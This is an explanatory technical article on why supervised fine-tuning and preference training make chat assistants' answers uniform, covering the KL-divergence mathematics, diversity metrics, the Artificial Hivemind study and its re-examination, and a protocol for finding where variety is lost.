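# Why fine-tuned assistants sound alike although their training should reproduce many writers

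## What training on many writers should produce

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. To generate text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Companies that build chat assistants first train a model on an enormous amount of general text. The resulting base model is fluent but does not reliably answer what a user asks. The companies then collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an answer, and train the base model further to predict the answers. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many assistants then go through preference training, which adjusts the model using judgments about which of two answers is better, either by reinforcement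 learning from human feedback (RLHF) or by a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The demonstrator of an answer is whoever wrote it, either a person (a writer) or a model (a teacher model). A big dataset can have many demonstrators with different habits: one opens with "Sure", another goes straight to the point, and a third asks for more information first. Since SFT trains the model to predict all of them, the assistant ought to sound like a different person from one answer to the next, but mostly it doesn't. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state that the usual fine-tuning method often makes a model's answers less varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that this reduction is often mentioned but has had little formal testing.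 A short mathematical argument shows what training should produce, under assumptions that turn out to matter a great deal.

### What the loss measures

During SFT, the prompt serves as a fixed prefix, and only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. For each of these tokens, the training code takes the probability the model gave to the token the demonstrator used and computes its negative natural logarithm. This loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 3.00 for a probability of 0.05, and zero for a probability of 1. The average over all demonstrated tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation. The probability of a text is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so the losses along an answer add up to the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability. We can therefore reason about whole answers even though training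 happens token by token.

Now fix a prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the demonstrators respond with answer y, and q(y) for the model's probability of the same answer. With plenty of demonstrations, the average cost per answer approaches

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Adding and subtracting log p(y) inside the sum splits this in two:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

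H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how spread out they are. It is zero when everybody always gives the same answer. Training does not change H(p), so one can drop it from the optimisation, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) does for a model that copies a teacher. The remaining term is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, bases the whole account of language-model training on it. Forward KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If nothing restricts the model, the loss is therefore lowest exactly when q = p.

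The distribution p is a mixture of the individual writers' distributions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives this for data from several experts, where one expert is chosen at random to respond to each input. In that case, p is the plain average of the experts' distributions, and the model with the lowest cross-entropy reproduces that average. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) allows the experts unequal weights, which may also depend on the input. For an assistant, sampling from the mixture is equivalent to picking a demonstrator at random, in proportion to how many answers to that prompt each one supplies, and then taking an answer by that demonstrator.

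Suppose three writers answer the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?" Writer A supplies 50 percent of the answers, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and for simplicity each always opens with the same word, "Sure" for A, "Blot" for B and "Depends" for C. The lowest possible loss on the opening word is 1.03 nats, the entropy of 50/30/20, and only a model that uses the three words in those proportions reaches it. A model that mostly imitates A, with probabilities 90/5/5, has a loss of 1.55, and one that treats the three writers alike has a loss of 1.10. A model that never opens with C's word has an infinite loss as soon as the data includes an answer by C.

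Training can reproduce the mixture of writers even though each demonstration pulls towards a single token. The training target at each position is one-hot, meaning probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on everything else. Li and colleagues calculate how one such example changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Up to a step size, the score of the demonstrated token rises by 1 minus its current probability, and the score of every other token falls by that token's current probability. For the 90/5/5 model, a demonstration by B shifts the three scores by −0.90, +0.95 and −0.05. Averaged over the writers in their proportions, the shifts are −0.40, +0.25 and +0.15, which is p minus q for each token. The average shift is zero when q equals p, which is when the model matches the mixture.

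### Why the writers do not average out

Training would blend the three writers into one middling writer only if it used a different loss, such as squared error. For example, two drivers meet the same obstacle, and one steers left (−1) while the other steers right (+1). A model that outputs a single number and minimises squared error does best by choosing 0, which takes it straight into the obstacle, because the average squared error there is 1, compared with 2 for copying either driver.

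This problem is familiar in robotics. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), on imitation learning for self-driving cars, notes that when drivers at an intersection may turn left or right, training with squared error yields the mean of their actions, which may be an action nobody should take. In *ABC*, Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) describe a quadcopter that could pass a tree on either side but flies into it. When they trained a standard imitator on demonstrations clustered around −1 and +1, it predicted −0.07. In a navigation task with two possible targets, it earned a reward of 758 or 779, depending on the target, when trained on routes to just one, and 0.22 when trained on both sets of routes.

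These results are confusing because Hudson and colleagues trained the imitator by maximum likelihood, the same principle as SFT. The trouble came from requiring the imitator to express its choice as a Gaussian, which has a single peak. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) notes that maximum likelihood with a single round Gaussian amounts to minimising squared error. A language model has a separate probability for each token, and no token lies halfway between "Sure" and "Blot". If "left" and "right" were tokens in the driving problem, cross-entropy would be lowest when each had a probability of one half. The model still averages, but it averages probabilities, so every writer remains represented.

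### Why one answer tends to follow one writer

A sampled answer can occasionally start like writer A and continue like writer B, since the model makes a new draw at every token. This happens less than one might expect, because the opening words are evidence about who is writing, and each later draw depends on them.

Suppose writer A opens 90 percent of answers with "Sure", writer B opens 20 percent that way, and they wrote equally many answers. Then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 of all answers open with "Sure", including 0.45 that come from A. The probability that A wrote an answer that opens with "Sure" is therefore 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. After "Sure", a model that matches both writers must weight A's next-token probabilities by 0.82 and B's by 0.18. If the answer opens with anything else, the probability that A wrote it is only 0.11, so the rest will probably read like B.

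Further cues quickly make the writer easier to identify. Suppose A puts an exclamation mark in the first sentence 80 percent of the time and B 10 percent, whatever the opening word. After "Sure" the odds on A were 4.5 to 1, and an exclamation mark raises them to 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97. A sentence or two is therefore enough to distinguish writers with distinct habits. When writers are hard to tell apart, a mixture of them can go unnoticed. In the terms of *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, the words already written are part of the input, and the experts' weights depend on the input.

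This guess about the writer should emerge as a by-product of predicting the next token well, without anyone programming it. There is a hint from chess that trained models do make such guesses. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to predict the next move in human games, with no information about the players' ratings, and report that its internal representations captured the identity of the two players as well as who was ahead. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of those representations, which does not show that the moves in one generated game stay in one player's style.

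Ten sampled answers to the tablecloth prompt should therefore include about five in A's style, three in B's and two in C's, each fairly consistent within itself. The chance that all ten are in A's style is below one in a thousand, so an assistant that gives ten such answers is almost certainly not drawing from this mixture.

### Mode-covering, mode-seeking and a common mistake

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Exchanging the two distributions gives the reverse KL,

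KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

which weights each answer by how often the model produces it instead of how often the demonstrators do. Forward KL is mode-covering: it penalises giving low probability to anything the demonstrators do. Reverse KL is mode-seeking: it penalises producing what the demonstrators would not, and tolerates leaving some of their behaviour out. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that SFT minimises a forward KL and classes it with the mode-covering methods for that reason. With the three writers the difference looks like this:

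| What the model does | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A, B and C at 50/30/20 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows them at 90/5/5 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Drops C, keeps A and B in proportion | infinite | 0.22 |
| Follows only A | infinite | 0.69 |
| Keeps the proportions, but gives 10 percent of its answers in a style nobody used | 0.11 | infinite |

A model that can represent the mixture exactly has the same optimum under forward and reverse KL. In the top row of the table, the full mixture has a reverse KL of zero, while dropping C gives a small but positive value. It is therefore wrong to conclude, as people often do, that SFT preserves variety and that anything with a reverse KL in it destroys variety.

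For language models, forward and reverse KL converge to the same solution when properly estimated. Li and colleagues explain in a footnote that both are relatively easy to optimise because tokens are discrete, and they call the matter a common source of confusion. *SelecTKD* (2025) derives the same result for a model that copies a teacher. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a target that has more than one peak. A single Gaussian fitted to that target covers one peak under reverse KL and spreads across all of them under forward KL, whereas a flexible categorical distribution recovers the target under either. The Gaussian example is the one usually repeated, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) labels it "capacity mismatch" because a single Gaussian cannot represent several peaks.

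The two divergences give different results when the model is too limited to represent the whole mixture. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact result for the extreme case, where the model can copy only one component of a mixture whose components do not overlap. The reverse KL is then minus the logarithm of that component's weight, which is 0.69 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C. Minimising reverse KL therefore selects A, the most prolific writer, and nothing in the calculation penalises leaving out the other two. Forward KL is infinite for all three, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

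*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that forward and reverse KL share an optimum only given enough capacity and exact optimisation, and that these conditions rarely hold when a small model copies a large one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* provides some support for this objection. When a model of 546 million parameters was trained to copy one of 1.82 billion, forward KL ended at a cross-entropy of 2.42 on the data and reverse KL at 2.70, so the two runs did not reach the same solution. However, cross-entropy favours forward KL, and the comparison doesn't directly measure variety. If training stops early, the path towards the optimum also matters. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that in a simple categorical setting both divergences should in principle reach the target,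 but that reverse KL moves probability more aggressively along the way and takes it from the less likely options.

Adding an entropy term, a bonus for spread-out answers, also gives the forward and reverse versions of the training objective different optima, even for a perfectly flexible model. Neither optimum is the mixture, and Li and colleagues point out that the difference remains however well one optimises. For the reverse version, they show that the model's optimal probabilities are proportional to the demonstrators' probabilities raised to a power below 1. Their own training method, GEM, uses a power of 0.7, which turns 50/30/20 into about 45/31/24.

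The label "mode-covering" is therefore weak evidence that SFT did not make an assistant's writing uniform, and the use of reverse KL somewhere in the pipeline is weak evidence that reverse KL did. It is more useful to examine the assumptions behind the mixture result.

### The conditions

The demonstrations have to vary within each kind of prompt, not just across the dataset, because the mixture of writers depends on the prompt. A dataset with a hundred writers can still have only one for each topic. If one writer wrote all the answers to medical questions, the mixture for a medical question contains only that writer.

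Each prompt also needs answers from enough writers. Zhang and colleagues assume infinite data and a model that can take any form, a setting they call idealised. If a prompt has only one demonstrated answer, p is one-hot, and the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer probability 1. Li and colleagues' main criticism of cross-entropy is that, with a single observed token, training keeps raising that token's probability with no natural stopping point and lowers the probability of every alternative, including sensible ones. Their analysis treats one prompt in isolation, which can overstate the problem. In a real model, similar prompts have similar internal representations, so B's answer about a wine stain has some effect on the model's answer about a coffee stain, and the writers can balance each other across neighbouring prompts. The mathematics above doesn't show how well this substitutes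 for several answers to the same prompt, which depends on the size of the dataset and the length of the training.

The proportions also have to carry over to prompts that were not in the training data. Aboulalaâ notes that training brings the model close to the data by construction, but minimising the loss does not establish that the model is also close to the distribution behind the data. For the proportions to carry over, the model must be calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the occasions when it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.55, the demonstrators would have written "Sure" 55 percent of the time. Training with cross-entropy favours calibration, since the true frequencies minimise it. But the mixture result needs calibration on each kind of prompt separately, which is a stricter requirement than calibration over all prompts taken together. If 55 percent of all demonstrated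 answers open with "Sure", a model that gives it 0.55 on every prompt is calibrated overall, even though it gives "Sure" the same probability on a request for a letter of condolence.

Whoever runs the model has to sample at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the token probabilities before the draw, sharpening them below 1 and flattening them above 1. Aboulalaâ says that drawing from the unmodified probabilities is the only rule that yields an exact sample from the fitted model. Discarding unlikely tokens before the draw also makes the sample inexact. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the experts. This helps in chess because the vote removes individual blunders. Their models trained on players rated at most 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. On the tablecloth prompt, the same majority vote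 selects A every time.

Finally, later training must not shift the distribution. Preference training by RLHF typically maximises a reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model that SFT produced. GX-Chen and colleagues restate the known optimum of this objective, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If A, B and C earn equal rewards, their proportions stay the same. If A's answers earn 0.1 more than the others and β is 0.1, a 50/30/20 split becomes 73/16/11. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the same lead multiplies A's odds by more than 10⁴³. Even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would produce these shifts, because they are part of the objective's correct solution.

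If an assistant writes in one voice, either at least one of these conditions has failed, or the mixture was already uniform and the training worked. The second possibility is worth considering even when the writers look varied. Suppose A, B and C open 90, 85 and 95 percent of their answers with "Sure" and agree on nothing else. The mixture then opens with "Sure" about 90 percent of the time on every prompt, and a model that matches its demonstrators perfectly does the same.

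## Measuring whether an assistant sounds uniform

People who complain that an assistant sounds uniform may mean different things. One complaint is low per-prompt variety, which means that repeated answers to one prompt hardly differ. For example, a user might ask for a bedtime story five times and get one about a lost fox every time. Another complaint is about shared features, which are traits of wording, layout or tone that recur in answers to many different prompts, as when a recipe, a cover letter and tax advice all begin by restating the question. A third is that different models resemble each other, as when another company's assistant also writes about a lost fox. These need separate measurements, because an assistant can do well on one and badly on another.

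### Why varied answers can share a voice

Suppose ten writers each supply the same number of answers about stains. Each recommends a different remedy, but all of them open 90 percent of their answers by restating the question. A perfect imitator recommends each remedy a tenth of the time, so two of its answers to the same prompt agree on the remedy 10 percent of the time. Two answers drawn at random from the dataset agree just as often, so training has lost no variety. Yet two random answers match on the opening 82 percent of the time, because both restate the question with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and neither does with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

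If a share f of answers has a trait, the probability that two random answers match on it, meaning both have it or both lack it, is f² + (1 − f)². This is 0.50 when half of the answers have the trait and 0.905 when 95 percent do. A few traits that are each found in most answers are together enough for a recognisable voice. If five independent traits each appear in 90 percent of answers, 59 percent of answers have all five.

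Conversely, when each topic has only one writer, a model that imitates those writers well gives similar answers each time it gets the same prompt, but its answers on different topics have little in common.

Readers also see many more answers from one assistant than from any one person, so an assistant that matches its writers exactly can still seem more uniform than they did. Someone who reads ten answers on a web forum is reading ten people, most of them only once, and may think that restating the question is a convention of the forum. The same person may read a thousand answers by one assistant, 900 of which restate the question, and will attribute the habit to that assistant.

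### Measures of per-prompt variety

Researchers measure per-prompt variety by sampling many answers to the same prompt and comparing them. The measures differ in what counts as repetition.

The simplest measures count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. "Rub salt on the stain and wait" and "Rub soap on the stain and wait" contain twelve word pairs in total, eight of them different, so they score 0.67. "Blot it with a cloth" and "Dab the mark using kitchen paper" share no word pairs, so they score 1, the maximum, even though they give the same advice. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the others and averages the results, so a high value means repetition.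 It also misses similarity between answers that give the same advice in different words.

These scores also depend on the number of answers, because common phrases recur as a pool grows and the share of distinct n-grams falls. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from people. They point out that this difference in sample size alone would have produced a large gap in a pooled score, so they compared answers in pairs. For each pair, they divided the number of four-character sequences found in both answers by the number found in at least one, then averaged over pairs. The expected value of this average doesn't depend on the number of answers.

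Embedding measures are meant to recognise paraphrases. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two pieces of advice about blotting would have a high similarity despite their different words. But cosine similarity also depends on topic, wording and format, and there is no natural cutoff above which two answers count as the same.

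The Vendi score turns all the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different answers. For n answers, one divides the n × n table of similarities by n, computes its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score of n answers is 1 if they are all identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. Any fault in the similarities affects the score, which also depends on sample size. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1.6 for three answers, 2.4 for ten and 3.5 for fifty.

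Contradiction-based diversity uses a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This detects differences that embeddings can easily miss, such as the one between "use hot water" and "never use hot water". It is less informative for stories or slogans, where two very different answers may not contradict each other.

NoveltyBench, a benchmark for variety, counts distinct answers. A classifier trained on human judgments determines whether two answers are different enough to count separately. The count is easy to interpret, but given one pair of answers that people consider equivalent and another they consider different, the classifier rates the second pair as more different only about 81 percent of the time.

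Whether a model appears to lose variety can depend on the measure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that during assistant training of the Olmo 3 family of open models, a distinct n-gram score held steady or rose while embedding-based variety fell. A contradiction-based score also fell on most tasks, but on story prompts the paper still judged the models' narratives to be logically distinct.

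### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues published the best-known measurement on real user questions, *Artificial Hivemind*, in October 2025. They extracted about 26,000 open-ended queries, meaning ones with many acceptable answers, from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and chatbots. For the main test, they chose 100 of these queries and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. They set the temperature to 1 and top-p to 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same prompt.

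The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The study's reference values, for answers to unrelated prompts, were between 0.1 and 0.2. When two different models answered the same prompt, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also returned an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the match is little evidence of similarity between different companies' models.

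Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each query, out of 1,250 from the 25 models, and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. Their main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". When they plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They use the name "Artificial Hivemind" for the overall pattern of repetition within each model and convergence between models.

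Jiang and colleagues also compared automatic judges with people. They collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models used as judges. The automatic scores correlated less well with human ratings among answers that people considered about equally good, and among answers that people disagreed about. This would matter for any pipeline that uses such scores to choose between answers, because a judge may consistently prefer one of several equally good styles. However, part of the drop is probably a statistical effect, because removing the clearly good and clearly bad answers narrows the range of human ratings, which lowers the correlation even if the judge is as accurate as before.

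### What the re-examination found

A re-examination from September 2026 used the original answers from 43 of the models and new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It reproduced the basic measurement, an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers to the same prompt, but disputed what that number means.

The re-examination checked the time metaphors by labelling what each answer compared time to, instead of relying on a plot. Of 750 new answers, 80.5 percent used a river. In the original data, 90.2 percent used a river, 4.5 percent a thief, and 3.3 percent weaving of any kind. The rest were rarer comparisons, bringing the total to 144 different ones, or 78 without one model that tended to answer with a list of ideas. The answers were therefore concentrated on a single idea, if anything more strongly than the plot suggested, and the picture of two clusters was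 wrong. "Time" was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that the re-examination tested, so it is a poor guide to the others.

The threshold of 0.8 is a more serious problem. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look alike when compared with answers to unrelated prompts, which differ in topic, vocabulary and format. The re-examination instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of them were above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm was used to identify different ideas.

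Same-prompt pairs in the original study still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs in this stricter baseline. The true excess might be larger, because the baseline also consists of model answers. If all models write in a similar register, the different-idea pairs are more similar too, which hides part of the uniformity the comparison is meant to detect.

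Average similarity also doesn't show what kind of repetition a set of answers has. Suppose two thirds of the pairs of answers share an idea and have a similarity of 0.85, while the other third have different ideas and a similarity of 0.70. The average is 0.80. A set with no dominant idea, in which every pair has a similarity of 0.80, has the same average. The share of answers that use the most common idea distinguishes the two cases and is easier to explain to someone who has never heard of embeddings.

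The 50 most similar answers came from eight models. They would have come from one if each model's answers were similar only to each other, and from about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote the answer. Eight is well below 22, so the models' answers are far from fully mixed. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

The biggest gap in both studies is that neither reports human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. If 80 percent of people asked for a time metaphor would choose the river, a model that chooses it 80 percent of the time is reproducing its writers faithfully. The re-examination collected a few human answers in a pilot but left them out of the results because most appeared to come from language models, a problem for anyone who recruits writers online today.

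### Whether sampling or prompting changes the measurements

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which has a stricter cutoff for unlikely tokens when the top token is more probable. They discarded tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability and raised the temperature to 2. The similarity was still above 0.8 for 61.2 percent of response pairs and above 0.7 for 81 percent. They concluded that a general remedy had to come from training.

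According to the re-examination, the failure of one sampling method does not show that other changes at the time of use would fail too. It also gives a reason to doubt that min-p increases variety, because a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers collected found no advantage over ordinary sampling. If min-p does not increase variety, the experiment is weak evidence about whether better sampling could help.

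It then tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 15 models and twelve topics, with 50 answers for each combination. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, and another asked the model to act as a poet known for startling images. All five raised embedding-based variety. With the poet wording, one measure of how many dimensions the answers occupy rose from 13.8 to 44.8. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

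The number of ideas hardly changed, though. The effective number per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, and the rewordings roughly doubled the share of answers that could not be assigned to any idea. The re-examination did not assess quality either. The results show that a prompt can shift the measurements considerably and make the favourite idea less dominant, but it is still unknown whether readers would find the answers more varied or better.

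Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026. They now describe two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional projection, call the comparison with unrelated prompts a reference for scale and not a matched baseline, and present training as one part of a remedy alongside sampling. These changes match the three main objections, although the revised paper does not cite the re-examination. Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply.

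### Comparison with human answers

Davey and colleagues added the missing human answers. They took 390 prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and chose prompts with at least three human answers where possible. They sampled 50 answers to every prompt from 23 open-weight models, using the same temperature and top-p as the original study, and averaged the similarities within each prompt before comparing models with people.

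| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Davey and colleagues deliberately compared one model with several people, because many users consult one assistant where they would otherwise hear from many people. One person asked the same question 50 times would also repeat themselves, but comparing the model with several people is the right way to test the mixture result, under which two answers by the model should differ about as much as answers from two random writers. By that standard, a single model's answers are far too similar. However, the volunteers are not necessarily the people whose answers trained these models, so the gap does not establish that training failed to reproduce its demonstrations.

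Comparing the similarity among different models with the similarity among different people is a fairer test of the complaint that models resemble each other. This gap is smaller, at 0.093, but the models were more alike than the people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. The table also shows that a user gets more variety by switching to another model than by asking the same one again, but less than by asking another person.

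Davey and colleagues checked whether the same-model gap depended on their choice of measure. It appeared in every language with two other embedding models, and also with the count of four-character sequences, where answers from the same model scored 0.275 and answers from different people 0.133. Length could also have produced the gap, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. When they cut every answer to its first 500 characters, the gap in the four-character count fell only from 0.141 to 0.138. This is a crude correction, because it shortened 80 percent of the model answers and only 38 percent of the human ones, and so often compared the opening of a model's answer with a complete human answer. They did not repeat the comparison between different models with these other measures or with shortened answers, so the evidence for convergence between models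 is less secure.

High variety scores can also be misleading. Two of the smallest models in the study looked very diverse in languages such as Japanese and Basque, but they were producing incoherent strings of characters. Models that translated better into a language tended to write less varied answers in it. This is a correlation, and Davey and colleagues do not claim that competence in a language reduces variety.

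### Measures of shared features

None of these figures measures a voice that carries over from one topic to another. Embeddings are little help in measuring one. In the re-examination, answers to different prompts had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Even if a model restates the question in every answer, the answer's position in the embedding space still depends almost entirely on its topic.

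Measuring uniformity requires counting shared features. An evaluator collects one answer to each of many different prompts, lists the suspected traits (such as a restated question, a bulleted list, or a closing offer of further help), and records the share of answers with each trait. Counting the same traits in human answers to the same prompts shows whether the assistant's rates are unusual. This method misses any shared trait that isn't on the list.

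Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, measures the rates of many small features that writers seldom control deliberately, such as function words, sentence lengths and grammatical constructions. Researchers can compare an assistant's rates with those in human text, or train a classifier to identify a passage's author and test it on new topics. If the classifier recognises an assistant across topics, the assistant's writing has persistent features. But classifiers can also recognise many individual people, and they may rely on cues that no reader would notice.

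For diagnosis, it is more useful to train the classifier to tell the assistant's answers from the demonstrations. If the assistant has learnt the mixture exactly, no classifier can do better than chance on new prompts, because the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. If readers hear one voice but the classifier does no better than chance, the voice was probably already in the demonstrations. If the classifier succeeds, the features it relies on indicate what training or sampling has changed. A classifier can also fail because it is too weak to detect a difference that exists, so it should first pass a test on a model with a known habit.

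Stories can share a structure even when their wording differs. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that stories became less varied in their type of opening and their emotional arc (the rise and fall of feeling over the plot), even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Developers had judged those methods by lexical and embedding measures, which can improve while every story still moves from trouble to consolation. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference training picks up an implicit preference for certain patterns and amplifies it.

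### A minimum protocol

For measuring per-prompt variety, a reasonable minimum is 50 answers to each of at least 30 open-ended prompts, which is what Davey and colleagues used for each language. An idea that the model uses 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers, but only a 40 percent chance in ten. A small sample can therefore miss many rare ideas and make it look as if the model has no variety at all. For shared features, the number of prompts matters more. One answer to each of 200 prompts is enough to estimate the frequency of a trait that occurs 90 percent of the time to within about four percentage points.

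The samples should come from the model's unmodified probabilities, at temperature 1 and without discarding any tokens. Both hivemind studies used a top-p of 0.9, which removes the least likely tokens and so understates the variety the models had learnt. If users get answers generated with different settings, a second set of samples with those settings shows how much the settings add to the uniformity.

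The best baseline is the demonstrations themselves, if several people answered each prompt. Otherwise, one can commission answers from at least three people per prompt, making sure they don't use an assistant, or use an existing collection such as OpenAssistant2. The fallback is a base model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares trained models with their base models on four benchmarks, including NoveltyBench. This measures how much variety the later training removed, but not how much people's answers would have shown. Base models also go off topic or become incoherent more often, so a fair comparison excludes incoherent answers from both models and reports how many it excluded.

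A comparison should set pairs of assistant answers to a prompt against pairs of baseline answers to the same prompt. For shared features, the assistant and the baseline should answer the same list of prompts. Their answers should also be similar in length, and it is better to ask for a length in the prompt than to cut the answers afterwards. A sensible report includes at least one lexical measure, one embedding measure and the share of answers containing the most common idea. Any score that depends on sample size should use the same number of answers from the assistant and the baseline.

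If the assistant's answers to each prompt are as varied as the demonstrations and show the same traits as often, SFT has reproduced the demonstrations, and the uniformity comes from the writers, their instructions or the filtering of their answers. If the assistant's answers are less varied or show a trait more often, the next step is to find the stage where the difference arises.

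## Finding the stage at which the variety is lost

An assistant's habits can enter at several stages. Writers submit drafts, reviewers and filters accept some of them as demonstrations, and SFT trains a model to imitate those. Preference training then adjusts the model, and the product runs it with its own sampling settings and often a system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not see. An evaluator can count a trait after each stage to see where its frequency jumps.

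### Counting one feature at five points

In an invented example, an evaluator counts how many answers end with an offer of further help, such as "Let me know if you'd like more detail."

| Source of the answers | Share with a closing offer | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw drafts | 20% | −1.39 | |
| Accepted demonstrations | 55% | +0.20 | +1.59 |
| SFT model at temperature 1 | 57% | +0.28 | +0.08 |
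| Final model at temperature 1 | 88% | +1.99 | +1.71 |
| Product as users get it | 95% | +2.94 | +0.95 |

The log-odds of a share p are log [p / (1 − p)], which is zero at 50 percent. They suit this purpose better than percentage points because several of the steps multiply the odds. If reviewers accept drafts with the offer k times as often as drafts without it, the odds rise by a factor of k from any starting point. Here they rise from 0.25 to 1.22, so k is 4.9. Changes near the top of the scale also look small in percentage points. The last step adds only 7 points, but it cuts the share of answers without an offer from 12 percent to 5 percent.

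Selection and preference training account for about three quarters of the total change of 4.33, the product's settings for most of the rest, and imitation for 2 percent. The SFT model reproduced the closing offers already common in the demonstrations, so a different SFT loss would hardly help. If only 20 percent of the accepted demonstrations had ended with an offer and the SFT model had still reached 57 percent, the loss and the length of training would be the most likely causes, even though users would see the same product.

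The comparison is valid only if the prompts are of the same kind at every point. The easiest way to ensure this is to keep a random sample of demonstrations out of training and give their prompts to the models. Prompts from the training set can give misleading results because the model may have memorised the answers. If training draws on some sources more often than others, the count of accepted demonstrations needs the same weights. Sampling both models as in the minimum protocol avoids attributing the effect of the product's settings to the training steps.

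Sample size matters most for the small steps. With 200 answers at each point, the change of 0.08 has a margin of error of about ±0.4. That sample is large enough to distinguish the change from those at the steps before and after it, but not from zero. With 2,000 answers, the margin falls to ±0.12.

As with calibration, the overall rate can match even when the model's behaviour on individual prompts does not. The evaluator can detect this by sampling several answers to each prompt. To trace per-prompt variety, the evaluator can apply the measures described earlier at the same five points.

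### What this accounting misses

The effect of removing one step can depend on whether the others remain. If each step's effect stayed the same size on the log-odds scale, undoing the selection of drafts would lower the product's rate from 95 percent to about 80 percent. Leaving out preference training would lower it to 77 percent, and removing both would lower it to 41 percent. A team that fixes one real cause may therefore see little improvement and wrongly conclude that it wasn't a cause.

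Changing one stage may also change how much a later stage affects the model. Suppose the SFT model ends every answer with an offer of further help. The judges in preference training then never see a pair in which only one answer has the offer, so their choices don't show whether they like it. If a better selection of drafts lowers the SFT model's rate to 20 percent, many pairs will have the offer in only one answer, and judges who like it can push the rate up again. Only retraining from the changed stage can show whether this happens.

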